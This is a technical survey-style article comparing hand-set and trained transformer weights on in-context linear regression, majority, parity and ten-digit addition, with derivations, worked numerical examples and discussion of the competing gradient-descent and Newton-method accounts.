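Comparing trained weights directly with hand-set ones is usually useless, but it works for a single attention layer that does linear regression. The layer's behaviour depends on two small matrices, which researchers could check against a hand-built construction almost by eye. Others later proved that no such layer can do better than the construction. Deeper networks match hand-built constructions less closely, and researchers still disagree about which algorithm these networks learn.

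### The task

*In-context learning* means learning a task from examples in the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. Linear regression is a simple case. The prompt contains $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers and each output is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The prompt ends with a new input $x_q$, and the model must predict $w \cdot x_q$. The vector $w$ is drawn at random for each prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

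The standard solution is *least squares*, which picks the $w$ with the smallest squared error on the pairs. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and $S = X^\top X$, the solution is $S^{-1}X^\top y$ whenever $S$ has an inverse. Gradient descent approaches the same solution step by step, without inverting $S$.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

The construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. To derive it, we start from the average squared error and its gradient:

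$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

One step of size $\eta$ from $w = 0$ gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat y = w_1\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i\cdot x_q)\, y_i .$$

This has the form of attention, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as keys and their outputs as values. It differs from standard attention only in that the weights $x_i \cdot x_q$ are raw scores, which can be negative and need not sum to one. The construction therefore uses *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax.

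Each pair is one token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the new input is the token $(x_q, 0)$. The weights are

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n} I,$$

where $P$ multiplies the head's output before the residual connection adds it. The first two matrices keep only the input part of a token, and the third keeps only the output, with its sign reversed. The last entry of the final token changes from 0 to $-w_1\cdot x_q$, and the readout flips the sign.

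The same layer also changes the example tokens from $y_j$ to $y_j - w_1\cdot x_j$, which is the error that remains after the step. A second layer with the same weights would use these errors in place of $y_j$ and so take a second gradient step. $K$ such layers therefore perform $K$ steps.

### Comparing the trained layer with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten pairs and ten-dimensional inputs, whose entries were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They set the construction's one free number, $\eta$, by searching for the value with the lowest error on 10,000 tasks. They then compared the trained and constructed layers on 10,000 new tasks.

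The predictions were almost the same, and so were their *sensitivities*, meaning how much the prediction changes with each entry of the new input $x_q$. Because the prediction is linear in $x_q$, its sensitivities are the weight vector that the layer has in effect estimated, so comparing them covers all possible new inputs.

Two different algorithms could still give the same estimates, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. The layer's output depends only on the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$, and multiplying one by any nonzero number while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. They corrected for this by dividing the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplying the trained $PW_V$ by the same number. After the correction, the trained matrices visibly matched the construction. A layer with weights halfway between the trained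 and constructed ones also had the same loss as either, which one would not expect if the two layers worked differently.

Of the out-of-distribution tests, making the inputs larger was more informative than making $w$ larger. Doubling the inputs also doubles the outputs, so $\sum_i y_i x_i$ becomes four times as large and a step size tuned for the old range overshoots. The trained layer's error grew just as the construction's did, so the two share a failure that least squares would avoid. In contrast, any method whose prediction is proportional to the outputs would respond to a larger $w$ in the same way.

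The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single application. Its error soon diverged, as did gradient descent's. When they scaled each update by 0.75, both errors fell steadily and identically for 50 steps.

The agreement was weaker when the model used standard transformer components. A single softmax head could not match the gradient step, but adding a second head closed much of the gap. For small attention scores $s$, $e^s$ is roughly $1 + s$, so a softmax head adds an unwanted constant to each weight, which a second head can subtract. The trained weights showed this cancellation, with entries of opposite sign in the two heads. Layer normalisation worsened the performance and the agreement.

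The construction also requires each input to share a token with its output. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer model reached the error of only one gradient step. Just before the model's error dropped, the first layer's output at each token came to depend strongly on the next token. This suggests that the first layer joined each input to its output and the second took the gradient step. An induction head similarly needs a first step that records which token came before.

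### Why one gradient step is the best a single layer can do

Two papers explained the match by working out which weights minimise the training loss. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assume that the entries of the inputs and of $w$ are independent standard Gaussians and that the outputs contain Gaussian noise. They prove that all weights that minimise the loss make the same predictions as one gradient step with one particular step size.

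Their proof begins with the ideal predictor, which for noisy data is *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. Up to a constant, the loss is the average squared distance between the layer's estimate of $w$ and the ridge estimate $\hat w$. A single linear layer cannot compute $\hat w$, because that requires inverting a matrix. The key step is to show that replacing $\hat w$ in this loss with $\eta X^\top y$, the estimate after one gradient step, changes the loss only by a constant.

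Symmetry makes the replacement possible. Flipping the signs of $w$ and the noise flips all the outputs, and both versions are equally likely, so terms with an odd number of $y$'s average to zero. Rotating all the inputs also leaves their distribution unchanged, which forces the remaining averages to be multiples of the identity matrix. These multiples are the same for $\hat w$ and $\eta X^\top y$ if

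$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat w^\top X^\top y]}{\mathbb{E}[y^\top X X^\top y]} .$$

The two losses then have the same gradient for every setting of the weights. A layer that takes the gradient step brings the second loss to zero, so it also minimises the first.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treat inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, without noise. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, an optimal layer multiplies that part of the gradient by

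$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k\lambda_k} .$$

Multiplying the gradient by a matrix like this is called *preconditioning*. With ten examples and variances of 4 and 1, the factors are 0.20 and 0.63. With unlimited examples they would be 0.25 and 1, so the optimal layer takes smaller steps when it has fewer examples.

When all the variances are 1, the formula gives the estimate $w_1 = \frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which leaves a share $\frac{d+1}{n+d+1}$ of the variance in the answers unexplained. For ten examples in ten dimensions that share is $11/21$, or 52%, while least squares would make no error. The best single layer therefore solves the task rather badly, and the trained layer matches gradient descent because no single layer can do better. Mahankali and colleagues support this with a further theorem, which shows that the best layer still takes one gradient step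 on a linear regression problem even when a random neural network generates the outputs.

The theorems do not quite cover the original experiment, whose inputs were uniform rather than Gaussian. They also describe the lowest point of the loss without showing that training reaches it. A 2023 proof, which Mahankali and colleagues discuss, shows that gradient descent with infinitely small steps does. Some of von Oswald and colleagues' runs, depending on the seed, made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly fell. This delay disappeared with two heads.

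### Inputs that separate the algorithms

One gradient step and least squares give the same answer on some prompts, so those prompts cannot be used to tell them apart. For the examples $(1,0)\to 2$ and $(0,1)\to 1$, the rule is $w = (2,1)$, and the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is also $(2,1)$. If the multiplier $s = \eta/n$ is 1, one gradient step gives the least-squares answer.

Now replace the second example with $(1,1)\to 3$. The rule is still $(2,1)$, but the sum is now $2\cdot(1,0) + 3\cdot(1,1) = (5,3)$. Scaling this sum to $(2,1)$ would require $s$ to be both $2/5$ and $1/3$, so no step size works. The value that best fits the two examples is $s = 34/89$, which gives $w_1 = (1.91, 1.15)$.

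| New input | Least squares | One gradient step, best $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.91 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3.06 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.15 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.38 |

The difference between the methods' predictions also depends on the new input. The methods nearly agree on the two inputs already in the prompt. They differ most on $(-1,2)$, which lies close to the direction that the examples cover least.

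A preconditioned step is harder to rule out. For the second prompt alone, some matrix turns $(5,3)$ into $(2,1)$. But a trained layer has to use the same matrix for every prompt. With the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the sum always equals $w$, so only the identity matrix is right for every possible $w$. The identity fails on the second prompt, so testing both kinds of prompt rules out every fixed preconditioner.

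One gradient step can match least squares for every rule only when $S$ is a multiple of the identity, as it is when the inputs are perpendicular, equally long and cover every dimension. Random inputs come close to this when there are many more examples than dimensions, so giving the model more data makes the two algorithms harder to distinguish.

### Deeper models and second-order methods

With more layers, trained models did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them by letting each layer also change the inputs:

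$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j .$$

They call this variant GD++. In the second prompt above, $S$ has eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38, so it stretches one direction by a factor of 2.62 and the perpendicular direction by 0.38. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - s\lambda$, so a step that suits one direction is too long or too short for the other. The best compromise leaves 75% of the error in each direction. GD++ changes each eigenvalue to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the eigenvalues become 0.59 and 0.33, and the best step leaves 29% of the error in each direction.

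For a model that applied one layer twice, GD++ matched both the predictions and the weights with only one extra number, $\gamma$. For a model with five different layers, it matched the predictions almost perfectly, but only after the researchers tuned $\eta$ and $\gamma$ separately for each layer. Their scaling correction was not enough to make the weights match. This is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, because the researchers arrived at GD++ only after plain gradient descent had failed to match. The theory of deeper models is also less complete. Ahn and colleagues prove that a form of GD++ is a critical point of the loss, where the slope is zero, but not that it is the lowest point.

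A rival account came from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They argue that trained transformers resemble *second-order* methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Their main example is Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix, which improves an estimate $M$ of $S^{-1}$ by

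$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2 .$$

Each Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains. If that fraction is $1/2$, the next three iterations reduce it to $1/4$, $1/16$ and $1/256$, whereas a method that halves the error each time reduces it to $1/4$, $1/8$ and $1/16$. The number of gradient steps needed to reach the same error grows exponentially with the number of Newton iterations.

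Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model, with softmax attention and a causal mask, on 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. To measure its progress, they froze the model and trained a new readout at each layer. They then found the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the readout's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially.

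They also used inputs on which the algorithms differ much more. Half the directions had 100 times the variance of the other half, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it did for evenly spread inputs. This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent, since 12 layers with one step each would allow only 12 steps.

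The experiment is much weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because it shows how fast the model's predictions improve but not which calculation improves them. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern with another second-order method, BFGS, and say explicitly that they do not claim the model uses Newton's iteration. Their own construction does not fit the trained model either, which has only 12 layers. The construction computes one iteration per layer and needs eight more layers for setup and readout, so 21 iterations would take 29 layers. Other constructions need different numbers of layers. The one in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) needs two layers of linear attention for each iteration.

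The two accounts are closer than they first seemed. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++ with well-chosen settings is itself a second-order method. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of layers proportional to $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of $S$ to the smallest. Newton's iteration has the same rate. Fu and colleagues accept this result and take it as support for their account. Both sides can reject plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Whether to call GD++ improved gradient descent or an approximate Newton method is then mostly a matter of naming.

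But GD++ does not describe every linear transformer. Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained models on prompts with different amounts of noise, where the best predictor has to estimate the noise and shrink its answer accordingly. The trained models outperformed GD++. Their weights rescaled each output according to its size and carried over part of earlier updates, as momentum methods do.

### Do pretrained language models do this?

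All these models were trained only on regression prompts, but the original hypothesis was much broader. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that transformers trained to predict sequences learn in context by gradient descent, although they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that a model trained directly to learn from examples provides little evidence about language models, which acquire this ability from ordinary text.

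Some of their evidence concerns weights. At the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, the construction would have zeros in over 99.99% of the entries of the query and key matrices, but the model's actual matrices are far denser. The weights of another model, GPT-J, also kept changing during training while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same. Neither point is decisive, because many different sets of weights, including dense ones, can implement the same algorithm.

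The argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, while language models' answers vary with the order of the examples in the prompt. This rules out an exact match with the construction. But a stack of gradient-step layers with a causal mask would also depend on order, because the error on each example would reflect only the examples before it. Shen and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by testing optimisers that are themselves sensitive to order, and they find that LLaMA's in-context answers still vary much more than those optimisers' results.

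They also compared outputs on four text classification datasets. LLaMA-7B either received up to eight examples in its prompt or was trained on the same examples by gradient descent. The two versions differed in accuracy and in which words they ranked as most likely. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the ranking less than switching from prompting to training did.

Shen and colleagues' comparison differs somewhat from the one the hypothesis calls for. The construction takes a few gradient steps on a small regression model represented inside the network, whereas they trained the whole language model, or one layer's value matrix, for 200 passes over the examples. They acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights for one that behaves like the hidden model, and conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their main objection still holds, because the regression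 experiments do not show what a language model does with text. This had not changed much by 2025. *Learning without training* (2025) describes implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis, but notes that work on standard transformers has largely used prompts made of input-output pairs.

### When the learned algorithm differs from the teacher's

Recent work on small models has found more varied results. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction that computes the least-squares answer directly, using layer normalisation for the division. Trained models used an additional mechanism to fit the answer better, and one training run may not have used normalisation for the division at all. The paper calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution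 to simple linear regression task using transformer* (November 2026), points out that gradient descent is nevertheless a natural candidate because it replaces the division with repeated multiplication and addition, which attention can do easily.

Researchers can also train a model to copy gradient descent and then check whether it does. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a layer on binary classification, with targets produced by ordinary gradient descent. The layer cannot reproduce ordinary gradient descent exactly, and the closest it gets is a normalised version, which rescales the gradient.

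*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, October 2026) reports a model that learns a faster algorithm than its teacher, gradient descent. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Here each step is an estimate of $w$, which the model appends to the prompt before computing the next one. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reproduce gradient descent's successive estimates. In the second, training no longer uses the teacher, and the loss measures how far each of the model's own estimates is from the true $w$.

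After the second stage, the estimates closely follow the *heavy-ball method*, which adds part of the previous move to each gradient step, just as a heavy ball rolling downhill keeps some of its speed:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\,(S w_t - X^\top y) + \beta_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $S$ and $X^\top y$ are now averages over the examples. No heavy-ball method supplied any of the training targets.

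The proof explains why this method appears. After $t$ steps, any estimate the model can write is a polynomial in $S$, of degree at most $t$ and with no constant term, multiplied by the true $w$. Gradient descent produces one such polynomial. With the best $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, the heavy-ball method produces the one with the lowest average error. The trained model can adjust every coefficient except the leading one, which shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. Its estimate at step $t+1$ therefore approaches the one given by the best polynomial of degree $t$, which the heavy-ball method reaches at step $t$.

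Cai and Cao needed data on which heavy-ball and gradient descent converge at different speeds. Earlier work on the same task used so many examples per dimension that $S$ was close to the identity, and in that case the two methods converge equally fast. Cai and Cao keep the number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, so the eigenvalues of $S$ stay spread out. For the same reason, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are better test inputs than $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

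The theorem requires a special starting point, freezes one block of the weights and allows only a number of steps that grows extremely slowly with the dimension. The experiments drop most of these restrictions. With 16 dimensions, 32 examples, 24 steps, random starting weights and a standard optimiser, the model closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. Leaving out parts of the procedure gave the following results:

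- A model that went through only the first stage performed like gradient descent.
- A model without position codes also performed like gradient descent, even after both stages. This makes sense, because momentum requires telling the latest estimate from earlier ones.
- Training from random weights with only the second stage was unstable and broke down.

The model writes out its estimates, so Cai and Cao could compare intermediate quantities without a probe. But matching estimates do not prove that the update rules match. The heavy-ball method uses only the last two estimates and changes its step size over time. In the proof, the trained layer applies the same multiple of $S$ at every step and can mix in all the earlier estimates. Its estimates approach the heavy-ball sequence because both are close to the best possible sequence, which other rules could also produce. One could test whether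 the layer uses older estimates by altering one from several steps back and leaving the last two unchanged. The heavy-ball method would give the same next estimate, whereas a layer that draws on the whole chain would not.

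## Majority, parity and addition: where hand-set and trained weights differ

The trained single layer that does linear regression matched its hand-set construction because no other weights do better. For a simple majority vote, many solutions work equally well, and training finds one that differs from the construction. Training mostly fails on parity once strings are long. Very small trained networks succeed at ten-digit addition, but researchers only partly understand how.

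### A majority vote by uniform attention

In the majority task, the input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the network must decide whether it contains more 1s than 0s. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) solves it with a single head. All the query and key weights are zero, so every score is the same and the head attends equally to every position. The value vector is $(1,0)$ for a 0 and $(0,1)$ for a 1. The head's output is therefore the share of 0s and the share of 1s, and the readout checks which is larger.

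The purpose was to prove that transformers are strictly more powerful with *saturated attention*, which divides attention evenly among the positions that tie for the highest score, than with heads that each read only one position. Transformers with single-position heads can compute no more than circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Such circuits cannot compute majority, which saturated attention can compute by averaging.

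Merrill and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on strings with an average length of 50 and tested them on strings up to about five times as long. Models without position codes did best. This shows that the task is learnable, but not that the models attended uniformly.

### What training finds instead

A small study posted on a forum in March 2026 compared hand-set and trained weights. Its model had one attention head and no position codes, feed-forward part, layer normalisation or residual connection. A linear classifier took the average of the head's outputs over all positions as input. In the smallest version, each vector was a single number, so only two attention scores mattered, one between tokens of the same value and one between tokens of different values. Uniform attention requires these scores to be equal.

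With ordinary softmax attention, none of the ten seeds came close to that. The same-value score ended near $+0.55$ and the different-value score near $-0.55$, so a 1 attended more to other 1s and a 0 to other 0s.

We can compute both solutions for a string of 11 tokens with six 1s, coding a 1 as $+1$ and a 0 as $-1$. Uniform attention gives every position the average, $1/11$. In the trained model, a position holding a 1 gives each 1 the unnormalised weight $e^{0.55} = 1.73$ and each 0 the weight $e^{-0.55} = 0.58$. Its output is

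$$\frac{6 \times 1.73 - 5 \times 0.58}{6 \times 1.73 + 5 \times 0.58} \approx 0.57 .$$

| | Uniform attention | Trained scores |
|---|---|---|
| Output at each of the six 1s | 0.091 | 0.566 |
| Output at each of the five 0s | 0.091 | −0.429 |
| Average over all positions | 0.091 | 0.113 |

Both averages are positive, so both solutions correctly classify the input as having a majority of 1s, but the trained solution's margin is about 1.25 times as large.

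The same calculation works for any string. Let $p$ be the number of 1s, $q$ the number of 0s and $n = p + q$. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two scores, and write $r = e^{\Delta}$ and $z = pq/n^2$. The average is then

$$\frac{p-q}{n}\left(1 + \frac{2z(r-1)}{r + z(r-1)^2}\right).$$

The fraction before the parentheses is the margin under uniform attention. If the string contains both symbols, the expression in parentheses is greater than 1 for every positive gap, so favouring tokens of the same value always increases the margin. The expression stays positive for negative gaps down to about $-1.44$. A range of attention patterns therefore solves the task at every length, and they cannot be distinguished by their accuracy on long strings.

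The formula also suggests why the trained scores stopped where they did. The margin is largest when $r = 1 + 1/\sqrt{z}$. For six 1s against five 0s, this gives a gap of 1.10, the same gap the study found. The closest votes have the smallest margins, so they contribute most to the loss late in training. An optimiser that increases the margin on those strings would not widen the gap further.

This is only a possible explanation. It was fitted to a known result, and the classifier can also increase the margin by scaling up its own weight. If it is correct, a model trained only on strings with nine of one symbol and two of the other should end with a gap of about 1.28.

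The study also trained models with saturated attention, for which the construction was designed. About half of the seeds succeeded with little data and about nine in ten with more, again by favouring tokens of the same value. A simple explanation for this preference is that saturated attention is uniform only if the two scores are exactly equal, and an optimiser will almost never make them so. A larger margin cannot be the reason, because if each position attends only to tokens of its own value, the 1s output $+1$ and the 0s output $-1$, and the average is the same as under uniform attention.

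Whether training worked depended on the optimiser. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, models trained on strings of length 11 were perfectly accurate at length 301 on all ten seeds. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy stayed at chance in the smallest model and reached only about 95% with vectors of length 1,024. AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights, did as well as Adam in small models but failed on six of ten seeds in the largest.

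Tied votes in the training data also lowered accuracy. Training on random strings of even length, about 22% of them ties labelled "no majority", gave an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 96% for odd lengths. Removing the ties brought it back to 96%, while an unequal mix of the two answers made no difference. In the study, ties count as inputs with no right answer, but by Merrill and colleagues' definition, a tie is not a majority of 1s. To classify it correctly, the network must put its threshold between 0 and $2/n$, the smallest winning margin at even length $n$. A threshold that suits short strings is then too high for narrow majorities in long ones, which could explain at least part of the drop in accuracy.

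These results come from one informal study of a very small model. A standard transformer may not learn the same scores, because its residual connections and feed-forward layers allow other solutions.

### Parity from a count and a position

Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a two-layer transformer that does this correctly for strings of any length. The transformer counts the 1s, finds the position whose number equals the count, and checks whether that position is odd or even.

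The network places a start token at position 0, so a string of $n-1$ bits has $n$ positions. Each position $i$ has two position codes, $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$. In the first layer, a head attends uniformly. If the string has $k$ ones, the head outputs $k/n$, as well as $1/n$ from the start token. The feed-forward part then computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,k-i) + \max(0,k-i+1)\Big],$$

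which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else, so it works as a flag.

In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another attends more to even ones. Both read the flag, and the network subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's. The string 1 0 1 1 0 has three 1s, so the flag is at position 3. With the attention scores set to $\pm1$, the start token receives the following.

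| Position | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention, odd-favouring head | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Attention, even-favouring head | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The difference is $(0.294 - 0.040)/6 = 0.042$. It is positive, so the network correctly answers "odd", but with a probability of only 0.51. For even $n$ the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, and the probability of the network's answer approaches 0.5. Layer normalisation can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but only without the small constant that practical implementations include.

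The attention in both layers depends only on position, so the attention maps contain no information about the input beyond its length. The same is true of the bracket-matching networks with uniform attention.

### Why training misses the parity construction

Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as their construction. None learned parity, and neither did transformers trained with many other settings.

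To see why this solution is hard to find, they started from the correct weights and varied the one that computes $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. For a string with 100 ones, a value of 1.005 splits the flag equally between positions 100 and 101, and the two heads cancel. At 1.01, the string appears to have 101 ones, so the flag moves to position 101 and the answer flips. At 1.02, the answer is right again. The loss therefore rises and falls rapidly as the weight changes, and its slope gives little information about where the correct value lies.

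Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that something similar holds for every transformer that computes parity on long strings, not just for that one construction. Their proof uses *average sensitivity*, the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length $n$. For parity it is $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For majority it grows only with $\sqrt n$, since a single bit matters only when the vote is very close. For reporting the first bit, it is 1.

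Sensitivity is a problem because heads average. One bit out of $n$ usually changes an average by about $1/n$, and the network has to amplify that difference into a different answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalisation, which greatly magnifies vectors whose entries are nearly equal. If $B$ is the product of the largest magnifications in each layer, $H$ the number of heads, and $C$ a quantity that grows steeply with the size of the weights, then

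$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

The right-hand side does not grow for majority, but for parity it grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification.

High magnification requires vectors with almost no spread. A small random change to the weights adds some spread, which makes the magnification collapse, and with it the sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a network computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights alters its outputs on long enough strings by about 1 in mean squared terms, apart from a correction that shrinks as the vectors get longer. With the two answers coded as $+1$ and $-1$, that is as bad as always outputting 0. The solution is therefore a *sharp minimum*, meaning that the loss rises steeply when the weights move even slightly away from it.

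They tested this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten seeds for each length and task. On parity, sharpness rose steadily with string length. On majority and two other tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful parity runs at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss fell.

Transformers can therefore learn parity on short strings, and training can reach a sharp minimum. Hahn and Rofin list as a limitation that the theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path of training. They also left out runs that did not converge, so their results don't show how often training succeeds. They measured sharpness but did not check how the successful models compute parity, and those models might use something other than a count and a flag.

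The theory explains more directly why solutions for short strings fail on long ones. An error in the weights that is harmless at length 20 can make the answer wrong at length 2,000. The theory also explains why writing out intermediate steps helps. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays small. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness remained low when the network did this, even for strings of about 300 bits.

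### Later results on parity

A transformer can compute parity without the unrealistic features of earlier constructions, such as position codes that depend on the string's length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes that dependence with a three-layer network, but every position must be able to attend to every other. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) goes further with a four-layer network that uses ordinary softmax attention, works with or without a causal mask, needs no layer normalisation, and has position codes that grow no faster than a power of the position. However, the proof requires no minimum margin between the correct answer and the alternative.

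They also prove that one layer is never enough for parity. In a one-layer network, once the last token is fixed, the score and value at each earlier position depend only on that position's bit. Each entry of a head's output is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The number of these ratios depends on the size of the network, not on the string's length $n$. The rest of the network applies a fixed test to the ratios, which can be rewritten as a condition on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree. A known theorem limits the average sensitivity of each sign to about $\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors, while parity has average sensitivity $n$. One layer can compute majority, whose average sensitivity is close to the limit.

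In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (September 2026), transformers trained on variants of counting and majority kept working on longer strings, but those trained on a variant of parity did not. Accuracy on one longer test set for majority was at least 96.8%. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives upper bounds on the error of a different learning procedure. For parity, the bound grows exponentially with length if the network must give the answer at once, but only linearly if it writes out the steps. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that the one-step version must fail.

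Sensitivity is only part of the explanation. *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) trained a GPT-style model for 10,000 steps on parities of different sizes. The model failed on parities of more than ten bits when every example was new, but did better when trained on a smaller set of repeated examples. The function was equally sensitive in both cases, so something about training also matters.

### A contest for the smallest adder

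Addition has a similar long-range dependence. In $9999999999 + 1$, a carry from the last digit changes all the digits before it. But a network that writes the sum starting from the units can deal with one carry at a time.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. The contest began after he asked two AI coding agents to train such a network. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. To qualify, a network must include at least one attention layer and get at least 99% of the contest's random test sums right. It must also generate the answer one token at a time, with no addition-specific code outside the network. The contest ranks hand-set weights separately from weights found by a general-purpose training method.

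In April 2026, the leading hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the leading trained entry had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had already described a smaller trained network, with 57 parameters, in March. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a hand-set network with five parameters, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes at a cost of $1.05. Both papers' networks got all 10,010 test sums right.

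### How a hand-set adder aligns digits and carries

Ganesan's five-parameter network has one attention layer with two heads. Its position code repeats every 11 positions, and a single number sets the scale of both the digit codes and the readout. A sigmoid (a smooth step function) switches the carry on or off. The network computes carries from digits it has already output.

A simple scheme shows how so few parts can be enough. Suppose the input lists both numbers from the units upwards, followed by the sum in the same order. Let $x_0, y_0$ and $z_0$ be the units digits of the two numbers and their sum, $x_1, y_1$ and $z_1$ the tens digits, and so on. Each number has ten digits followed by one sign, so matching digits are 11 positions apart and have the same position code.

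| Position code | 0 | 1 | … | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | … | $x_9$ | + |
| Second number | $y_0$ | $y_1$ | … | $y_9$ | = |
| Sum | $z_0$ | $z_1$ | … | $z_9$ | $z_{10}$ |

When the network is about to write $z_i$, the last token it has received is $z_{i-1}$. One head looks one column ahead. It finds $x_i$ and $y_i$ there and averages them, which gives half their sum. The other head looks in its own column and averages $x_{i-1}$, $y_{i-1}$ and $z_{i-1}$. Together with the network's own copy of $z_{i-1}$, this is enough to compute

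$$x_{i-1} + y_{i-1} - z_{i-1},$$

which is 9 or 10 if the previous column produced a carry, and 0 or $-1$ if it did not. Any threshold between 0 and 9 therefore detects the carry. In $57 + 68$, the units give $7 + 8 - 5 = 10$ and the tens give $5 + 6 - 2 = 9$, so both columns carry. The two signs count as zeros, which makes the first and last columns work without special treatment.

The network then adds the carry to $x_i + y_i$ and subtracts 10 if the result is 10 or more. To convert the resulting number $t$ into one of ten digits, it can give each digit $d$ the score $td - d^2/2$, which is highest at $d = t$. Several AdderBoard entries use a parabolic readout like this.

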